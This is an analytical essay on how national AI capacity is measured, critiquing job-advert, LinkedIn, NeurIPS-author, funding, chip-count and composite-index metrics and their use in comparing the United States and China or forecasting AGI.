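Lightcast counts job adverts that list AI skills. In 2025 these made up 4.7% of all adverts in Singapore, 3.3% in Spain and 2.6% in the United States. Stanford HAI's charts of these data do not include mainland China, so they can't be used to compare it with the United States.

Most jobs that require AI skills involve using AI or building ordinary products with it. Employers in finance and manufacturing post many of the adverts, and the skills they list include Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant. Stanford HAI's figures imply that there were about a million such adverts in the United States in 2025. The Economist counted 483 people credited with OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. Employers could double their demand for AI skills without adding anyone to a group like that.

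LinkedIn profiles are the other main source for the general workforce. Stanford HAI uses them to estimate the share of each country's LinkedIn members with AI skills or jobs, and Israel, Singapore and Luxembourg rank highest. Chatham House found that Stanford's ranking of AI skills and more than a dozen indicators in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index relied on LinkedIn data. It objected that members write their own profiles and some exaggerate, and that LinkedIn use varies by region, so the data may understate how common AI skills are in some regions.

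The distortion can go either way. Imagine two countries with ten million workers each, of whom 100,000 are AI specialists:

- In country A, 60% of all workers use LinkedIn, including 60% of the specialists. LinkedIn shows 60,000 specialists among six million members, or 1%.
- In country B, only 10% of workers use LinkedIn, but half of the specialists do because they want jobs abroad. LinkedIn shows 50,000 specialists among one million members, or 5%.

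Although the two workforces are identical, country A looks stronger when specialists are counted, and country B looks five times stronger when they are measured as a share. Comparing a country with its own past avoids part of this problem if the same kinds of people keep using the site. It doesn't help with China, which is also missing from Stanford HAI's LinkedIn charts.

Counts of authors and inventors measure research more directly. Stanford HAI uses a dataset from the firm Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, data and models. The dataset lists 220,520 people in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Stanford HAI concludes from these data that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but they exclude talent in China. According to the data firm Digital Science, as reported by The Economist, China has more active AI researchers than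 the United States, Britain and Europe combined. That total is generous, since 47% of the Chinese researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

Counting only people with doctorates would exclude 58% of the American authors and inventors in Zeki's data and 81% of the Indian ones. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* traces doctorate holders through their profiles on OpenReview, a site that conferences use to review papers. It finds that 79% of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China, and that researchers who return from abroad tend to do so after seven to ten years.

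### Where top researchers trained and where they work

The most detailed tracking of elite researchers uses authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo sampled authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences and recorded where they took their first degree, where they did graduate work and who employed them. After MacroPolo closed, The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference. The table combines The Economist's results with figures for the earlier years from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

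| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | not given | 12% |
| Working for a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working for a US institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |

The share of authors with a first degree from China who remained there rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025.

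Few Chinese researchers already established in the United States have left. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The Economist reports that among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had gone home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. These findings can both be true because the 28% includes people who returned soon after graduating, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already chosen to work in the United States. America's share has fallen mainly because of changes in who is joining the field.

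Part of the fall may come from changes in who publishes. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. If a professor in California joins OpenAI and stops publishing, the US share of authors falls even though nobody has left the country. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by following 87 named individuals, 41 of whom now work for companies.

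The Economist projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. That would require the changes since 2022 to continue at about the same pace. China's share rose by 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 but by only 9 between 2022 and 2025, so the trend may already be slowing.

### Birth, training or employment

Counting researchers by where they studied or by where their employer is based can reverse the ranking of countries. In 2019, 29% of authors had earned their first degree in China and 20% in the United States, but 59% worked for American employers and 11% for Chinese ones. American companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4 over the next few years, so employment better predicted which country would build the leading systems.

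There is a good reason to count researchers by where they work, because their employer provides the computers and owns the results. A leaked list of researchers hired for Meta's "superintelligence lab" in 2025 described half of them as being from China, but Meta owns whatever they build. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2023. Counting him by his doctorate would credit him to the United States, even though his company's Kimi models compete with American ones.

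Training is more useful for judging how many researchers a country will have later. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised American competitors in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. Country of birth is the least useful of the three, and the NeurIPS trackers do not measure it. They use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough substitute, so an Indian student who goes to college in Texas counts as American. Origin does help show how exposed a country is to changes in visa policy. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of the top talent at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019.

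Even employment has become a less reliable guide. By 2025 Chinese institutions employed more NeurIPS authors than American ones, but the United States still released more notable models. Most conference authors do not work at the leading laboratories, and a headcount counts them all equally. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, a move that changes each country's total by one.

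### Funding as a cause and as a sign of belief

In GAO's terms, funding can be both a driver and a signal. It pays for research, and it also shows what investors expect, which a forecaster might treat as informed opinion about AGI.

Investors want profits, and AI can be profitable without being AGI. By early 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $19 billion. Someone who expects AI to write software and answer customers' questions for decades, without ever matching people across most cognitive tasks, could still buy shares in either company. A surge in funding is therefore nearly as likely if AGI is distant as if it is close, and it is weak evidence that investors expect AGI (a likelihood ratio near 1). Investors also see the same benchmark results as everyone else, so a forecaster who treats those results and the investment that follows them as separate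 evidence counts the results twice.

Investors rely more on belief in some deals than in others. OpenAI raised $40 billion, which could pay for computing power. The round valued the company at $300 billion, which was an estimate of its future. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised a $2 billion seed round at a $12 billion valuation, when investors had little to judge except the founders.

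If funding mainly causes AI progress, better systems should follow investment after a delay, whereas if it mainly reflects investors' belief in AI, investment should follow impressive systems. Quid's figures since 2021 fit the second pattern better. Corporate investment in AI fell 44%, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, and did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, during this slump, so anyone using total investment to measure progress would have concluded that the field was slowing down.

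OpenAI spent about $0.4 billion on computing in 2022, less than 0.2% of corporate investment in AI that year. This spending led to the most visible advance, but it was too small to noticeably change the total.

Better evidence on whether funding causes progress would come from changes in funding unrelated to AI's prospects. A rise in interest rates, for example, makes risky investments less attractive in every industry. If laboratories that lost funding for this reason then fell behind similar laboratories that kept theirs, funding would be causing progress. Chinese guidance funds might allow a similar comparison if officials chose some companies for their location rather than their promise. Share purchases don't reveal when investors expect AGI or how likely they think it is, so researchers would have to ask them, or find an investment that pays off only if AGI arrives.

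### The case for early notice

Defenders of these metrics can argue that money and people have to be in place before AI can advance. A company must secure computers before it can train a model, and a student needs years of training before leading a research team. OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle became public in September 2025 but does not begin until 2027. It gave more than a year's notice of the computing power OpenAI expects to have, which no benchmark could have done.

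China's rise is probably the defenders' best example. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. MacroPolo published the 2022 figures in 2023, so its readers could see at least a year before DeepSeek R1 that China was assembling the people to build a competitive model. A benchmark comparison in 2022 would have suggested that the United States was comfortably ahead.

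This is a single success, chosen with hindsight, and it was a warning that one country was catching up with another. Nobody has a comparable case for AGI. An early warning also has to be judged by its false alarms. Governments have committed money and staff to ambitious AI programmes that fell short, as Japan did with its Fifth Generation project in the 1980s. The metric failed in the opposite way during the slump of 2021–23, when investment fell just before a major advance.

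MacroPolo (2019) cautioned that data on where Chinese-born, US-educated researchers take jobs might be a lagging indicator, because American visa restrictions were only beginning to affect their decisions. If researchers who return to China typically wait seven to ten years, as Tech Buzz China estimates, the 87% who were still at US institutions after six years may include many who have yet to decide.

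The defenders' argument is strongest for spending by the few companies that train the most capable models. If those companies cut their computing budgets sharply for several years, that would be a reason to expect AGI later, unlike the 44% fall in corporate investment, which turned out not to be one.

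## Computing power as a national metric

AI laboratories spend much of their money on computing power, and researchers understand its effect on AI models better than that of any other input. They can train a series of models that differ only in size and amount of data, then measure how performance changes. Nobody can run that experiment on a country's patents or venture capital. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told TIME that computing power is arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress.

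These experiments concern one model at a time, but a national metric adds up chips that many organisations use for many purposes. The experiments support such a metric only if the national total tracks the computation that goes into the country's best models.

### What scaling laws predict

*Training computation* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For an ordinary language model it is roughly

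C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

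A *scaling law* is a formula that relates these quantities to the model's performance. DeepMind researchers fitted a widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 25%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, and L is the average over many tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. If a developer divides computation between N and D in the best way, the law reduces to

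L = E + K/C^γ

with γ at about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in computation then removes about 29% of the loss above E.

Suppose E is 1.70 and a model has a loss of 1.95. Ten times the computation would cut the excess over E from 0.25 to about 0.18, and the loss to 1.88. The probability the model typically gives the correct token would rise from 14.2% to 15.3%.

Scaling laws are good at predicting small changes like this one. They do not predict whether the improved model can write a working program or run a company's accounts, and no value of the loss L marks the arrival of AGI. Forecasters who name an amount of computation at which they expect AGI must base that number on something other than scaling laws.

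The law also leaves out some now-important ways to improve a model. After a model has learned from text, developers now train it further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first of these "reasoning models", and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several laboratories followed within months, sometimes using several times less training computation. Better data can also help. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, after its developers carefully pruned and selected the training data.

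Testing the relation on recent models is harder because the leading American laboratories no longer disclose their training computation. Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and how long the developer used it, or from the formula for C. When it can do neither, according to Stanford HAI, it may infer computation from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose computation it knows. A test of whether computation predicts benchmark scores has to exclude those models to avoid circular reasoning.

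### How analysts count a country's chips

Analysts first convert different chips to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Chip sales are the best basis for estimating the world's total computing power. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI chips, estimates how much came from each type, and divides by estimated prices. For example, if Nvidia earned $20 billion from a chip estimated to cost $25,000, it sold 800,000 of them, but if the real price was $20,000, it sold a million. Epoch AI compares its results with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million of the newer Blackwell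 chips by October 2025. To get an error range, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Sales figures identify the buyer of chips better than their final location. Customs records help locate the chips, but different countries' records can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

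Satellite images show individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a data centre in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. The analysts worked in stages:

1. They looked for cooling towers of the kind that AI chips need.
2. They judged that a building was in use when its fans left coloured streaks in the images, which show that the blades were turning.
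3. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, and reached 170 megawatts.
4. They converted capacity into computing power using company statements and the efficiency of the chips Huawei had available.

The analysts can't see how many racks in the buildings hold chips, so they multiplied capacity by the district's reported occupancy rate of about 76%. If the buildings were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000.

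Comparing countries only by the electricity their AI data centres use would make China look stronger than it is. The Horinger estimate works out at 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

The number of chips smuggled into China can only be roughly estimated. Epoch AI made one estimate from cases in which chips left legitimate supply chains and another from the number of Chinese vendors and how much they resell. The two estimates should roughly agree because smugglers must both divert and resell every chip, and their ranges do overlap. The resulting estimate is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

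### China's total and share

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15%. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether that rise was real because their dataset covered so few of the world's machines. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers and treats its figures for China as lower bounds.

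Later estimates are based on chips rather than supercomputers. Epoch AI calculated from customs and production data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* instead counts by owner and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. It estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with a world total of 20 million.

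| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Destination of chips since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025, without smuggled ones | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips that Chinese firms can use, 2026 | not estimated | about 14% (9–24%) | ChinaTalk |

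Much of the difference between the figures for China comes from smuggled chips and rented computing power. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to its ownership figure would raise China's share to between 7% and 14% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. All these estimates put the United States far ahead, even though China's total is uncertain.

ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on demand. Its author calculated how many chips China would need to run its chatbots, recommendation systems and other services, added a cluster for training, and got a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, ChinaTalk again reached 2.8 million. The two estimates match even though their authors had not shared results beforehand, but the demand estimate depends heavily on the 20% assumption. The author's own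 range of 10% to 30% would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

Estimates from later in 2026 are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, put China's total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up a fifth of China's supply, and that the rented chips suitable for training advanced models equalled 1.2 million H100s. Together these figures imply a total of at least six million. China acquired more chips during the year, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

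China's industry statistics use a different unit, the exaflop, which is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for that year. That equals about 1.3 million H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 2.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. Anyone who compares exaflops across countries without checking the precision can be off by a factor of two from this alone.

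### From a ratio to a time lag

A country with fewer chips can reach its rival's present level later, as its supply grows and its methods improve. Forecasters estimate the delay using *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

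Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of g each year. The follower needs t years to reach the leader's present level, where gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

lag = log(R) / log(g)

If training computation grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, their product, g, is 15. A 5-fold gap then corresponds to a lag of log(5) / log(15) = 0.59 years, or about seven months. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, g is 7.5 and the lag is almost ten months. The table gives the lag in months for ratios of 5 (from Pilz and colleagues' shares), 7.2 (from Epoch AI's customs data) and 16 (IFP's estimate for the top American and Chinese laboratories), assuming training computation grows 5-fold a year.

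| Ratio | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 7.2 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 16.5 | 12.3 | 8.5 |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so errors in the chip count change it fairly little. Raising the ratio from 5 to 16 adds only about five months in the middle column. But the combined uncertainties still allow a lag of anywhere from five months to more than sixteen.

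The formula also assumes that both countries use equally efficient algorithms, which an outsider cannot verify by counting chips. If the follower's algorithms are twice as efficient as the leader's, a 5-fold gap in chips is only a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute, and the lag drops from seven months to four.

Growth rates can also change. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that the leading laboratories have been able to expand faster than this because they started with a small share of the world's supply. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the supply. If training computation grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, a 5-fold gap between two countries would amount to a lead of almost ten months instead of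 seven, even though the gap itself had not changed.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The lag varied between four and 14 months. The formula also gives seven months for a 5-fold gap with 3-fold algorithmic progress, but this match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because other defensible inputs would have given five months or a year.

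IFP calculated a lag of about 13 months from the 16-fold ratio, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. IFP then estimated that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months through *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Subtracting this brings the predicted lag close to the observed one, but IFP based the correction on limited evidence, so the agreement is a weak test of the formula. Epoch AI also dates models by public release. US laboratories often use their best models internally before releasing them, so ChinaTalk's author would add two months to the American lead.

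Even a correct estimate of the lag would not give a date for AGI. A forecaster could use it to predict that China would reach a given level of effective compute seven months after the United States, but would still not know which level AGI requires or whether any amount of computation would be enough with present methods.

### DeepSeek and export controls

US export controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on a whole country's computing power. In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and more powerful chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed, and the government banned those a year later. Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20 until April 2025. The government has since both tightened and loosened the controls. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced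 AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that let officials consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case.

Under these controls, DeepSeek still produced R1, which rivalled the best American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions, and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The $6 million referred to V3, which DeepSeek built R1 on. DeepSeek's technical report listed 2.788 million H800 hours for V3, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

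The reported computation is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula for C gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported hours at their 16-bit peak speed. They would have run at about a third of that speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

The dispute was mostly about what the price included. DeepSeek's figure covered the official training of V3 but left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its report. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Some readers mistakenly compared the $6 million for one training run with an American laboratory's whole budget.

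DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Chinese customers could buy legally until it was banned. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 116,000 before the ban, so V3 used less than 2% of that total. A country with several times fewer chips than its rival can still have enough to train one very good model, which is a serious weakness in using the national total to predict who will build it.

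The DeepSeek case does not by itself refute the idea that computation drives performance. A developer with better algorithms gets more effective compute from the same chips, and DeepSeek was unusually good at saving computation. But a forecaster who infers the quality of a developer's algorithms from its results can make any result fit the theory, by attributing surprisingly good models to good algorithms and bad models to poor ones. Testing the theory requires measuring the algorithms' efficiency separately, for example by training models with the old and new methods on the same chips.

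The argument over later Chinese models is more about where their computing power and data came from. Moonshot AI claims its Kimi K3 performs about as well as the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says a joint US–UK government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. He adds that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data obtained illicitly from US laboratories. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

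Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. ChinaTalk reports that one alleged campaign, by Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. The Chinese government rejects such accusations. If they are true, some of the computation behind Chinese models took place in American data centres, when American laboratories trained the models that Chinese companies copied. A count of China's chips would not include that computation.

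The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even if the claim is true, Huawei and its domestic rivals would have to produce far more chips to close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

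A new US rule may provide a better test. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November 2026, and since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to data centres abroad that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the computing power China can use to train advanced models. Losing all of them would make the American lead 1.5 times as large. By the lag formula with 15-fold growth, that would add less than two months to China's lag.

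ChinaTalk's headline gives a delay of six months. The two calculations differ partly because ChinaTalk's model projects several years ahead, but probably mostly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk estimates how long China's hardware supply would take to recover and leaves out algorithms. If hardware alone grows 2.5-fold a year, a 1.5-fold loss takes 5.3 months to make up. Months of delay in chips should therefore not be taken as months of delay in capability, and ChinaTalk warns that the capability gap is probably narrower.

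Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu has already delayed releases for lack of chips, and suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be difficult to tell how much is due to chips, because American laboratories have also made distillation harder.

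### Use, ownership and location

Developers need chips to train models, run experiments and run finished models (*inference*). ChinaTalk estimates that China needs at least 558,000 chips, of which a training cluster accounts for only 128,000. An official at a Chinese industry research centre forecast that inference would account for 85% of the country's AI computing power, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

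Differences in how countries use their chips can erase most of a large lead. If one country has five times as many chips as another but uses 10% of them for training, while its rival uses 40%, it has only 1.25 times as much computing power for training, and its lead shrinks from seven months to one. Inference also matters for progress, because it earns revenue that pays for more chips, and laboratories use finished models to produce training data and write code. No published national total reliably separates training from inference.

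The H100-equivalent rates chips by arithmetic speed, which can misstate how useful they are. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they are slow at arithmetic. ChinaTalk points out that the H20's fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 for running models, so the unit understates what China can do with these chips. For training, the unit may overstate the value of Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, so developers get less performance than the specifications suggest.

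Even within the United States, chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts those chips as the cloud companies'. Google's total includes chips that it rents out and chips that serve advertisements and search results. The size of the national total therefore doesn't show how much of it each leading laboratory controls.

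When a company or laboratory uses chips in another country, counting computing power by owner, user or location can change which country gets the credit. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs the two largest and gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Counting by location would credit these chips to Malaysia, while counting by user would credit most of them to China. As issued, the November rule did not cover data centres inside the United States. If a Chinese laboratory rented American-owned chips in Virginia to train a model, counts by owner and by location would credit the computing power to the United States, but the model would count as Chinese.

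## National totals, rankings and the leading laboratories

Even if analysts agreed on which country to credit with every chip, paper and dollar, combining the figures would raise two problems. Compilers rank countries by a composite index of indicators such as papers, patents and investment, and the index depends on the weights they choose. Analysts also add up the chips or researchers of a country's companies and universities to get a national total. This total does not show how much any single laboratory has, which matters because one laboratory may build AGI long before the others in its country.

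### From 42 indicators to one score

Stanford HAI publishes a composite index alongside its AI Index. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how they built it. They define AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. Their 2024 edition covers 36 countries and 42 indicators in eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The calculation has four steps:

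1. Rescale each indicator so that the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 100, using (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) × 100.
2. Take a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar.
3. Take a weighted average of the eight pillar scores.
4. Rank the countries by the result.

In 2023, for example, the United States had the most private investment in AI, at $67.22 billion, and China had $7.76 billion. If the country with the least investment had close to nothing, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China about 11.5. When a country has no data for an indicator, the team gives it the median of the other countries.

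Four senior members of the AI Index team each rated every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and the team used the median as the weight. Research and development got 10, economy 8, infrastructure 6 and policy 4. Education, responsible AI and public opinion got 2 each, and diversity got 1. The weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The four thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but marked both down because the data covered too few countries. They gave three indicators a weight of zero for the same reason, so only 39 of the 42 indicators affect the score.

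The United States came first for 2023 with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17 and the United Kingdom with 27.21. Singapore was tenth with 18.15.

Because every step is an average, the weights determine the most that a single indicator can add to a country's score. The number of notable models has 9 of the 70 units of weight in its pillar, and that pillar has 10 of the 35 units overall. The country with the most notable models therefore gains 100 × 9/70 × 10/35, or 3.7 points. The table applies the same calculation to other indicators.

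| Indicator | Most it can add to the score |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity of supercomputers | 4.6 |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4 |
| Internet speed | 3.7 |
| Notable models | 3.7 |
| Private investment | 3.6 |
| AI patents granted | 3.3 |
| Gender balance of AI talent | 2.9 |
| Mentions of AI in the legislature | 2.6 |
| Social media posts about AI | 1.5 |

Britain's legislators mentioned AI more often than any other country's in 2023, which earned Britain 2.6 of its 27 points. Counting those mentions is defensible in an index of activity, but reading the score as closeness to AGI means treating fast broadband as equal to building the most notable models.

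Computing power is also among the worst-measured inputs in the index, even though its effect on AI models is the best understood. The infrastructure pillar takes its figures for computing power from the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which relies on owners to submit their machines and leaves out most of the data centres where companies train AI models. Fattorini and colleagues say they lowered the pillar's weight partly because they had no figures on data centres.

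Rescaling also makes the score useless for estimating when AGI will arrive. If every country doubled its papers, patents, investment and computing power in a year, no score based on them would change, because rescaling only compares countries with one another. The leading country on an indicator scores 100 whether AI systems can barely hold a conversation or can do most office work. A country's score can fall while its AI industry grows, if the leader's grows faster.

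### How easily countries change places

Suppose country A scores 80 for research and 40 for infrastructure, and country B scores 50 and 75. The table shows their totals under three sets of weights.

| Weights (research, infrastructure) | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 65.0 | 59.4 | A |
| 10 and 9 | 61.1 | 61.8 | B |
| 6 and 10 | 55.0 | 65.6 | B |

The first row uses the Vibrancy Tool's own weights for these two pillars. Raising the infrastructure weight from 6 to 9 puts B ahead, although nothing has changed in either country. If A had led on both pillars, it would have stayed ahead under any choice of weights.

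Users of the Vibrancy Tool can change the weights with sliders on its website. Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the page that hosts the index, describes the default weights as the team's own assessment of relative importance.

In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested how much the weights affect a rival ranking, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index. The 2023 edition scored 62 countries on seven criteria. Research carried 26% of the weight, commercial ventures 24% and government strategy 4%. Tortoise acknowledged that the weights were subjective.

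The researchers kept Tortoise's data but replaced its weights with random ones. They did this many times, ranking the countries each time and recording how often each country ranked above each of the others. They then built a new ranking that placed one country above another if it had ranked higher in more than half of these rankings. In a second test, they drew random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, so research always counted most and government strategy least.

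| Country | Tortoise's rank | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

With fully random weights, about 30% of the 1,891 possible pairs of countries changed order, or some 570 pairs. South Korea could rank fourth or ninth depending on the test. Moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure was enough to swap Canada and South Korea.

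They also checked for double counting. Countries that scored well on research also tended to score well on commercial ventures and development, with correlations of about 0.86 and 0.85. A simple weighted sum may therefore count a single underlying strength several times. When they kept Tortoise's weights but used a formula that discounts overlapping criteria, Canada and South Korea swapped places, as did Israel and Germany.

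However, random weights are not neutral, because on average they give each criterion a seventh of the total. This more than triples the influence of government strategy and nearly halves that of research, and few people would choose such weights to judge a country's AI strength. Campello and colleagues also argue that their rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because they lie closer to the simulated ones, but this is expected because they built their rankings from the simulations.

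The United States and China kept the top two places in every simulation, so their lead does not depend on how the criteria are weighted. But the simulations all used the same seven criteria. If those criteria have little to do with AGI, the ranking is a poor guide to it under any weights.

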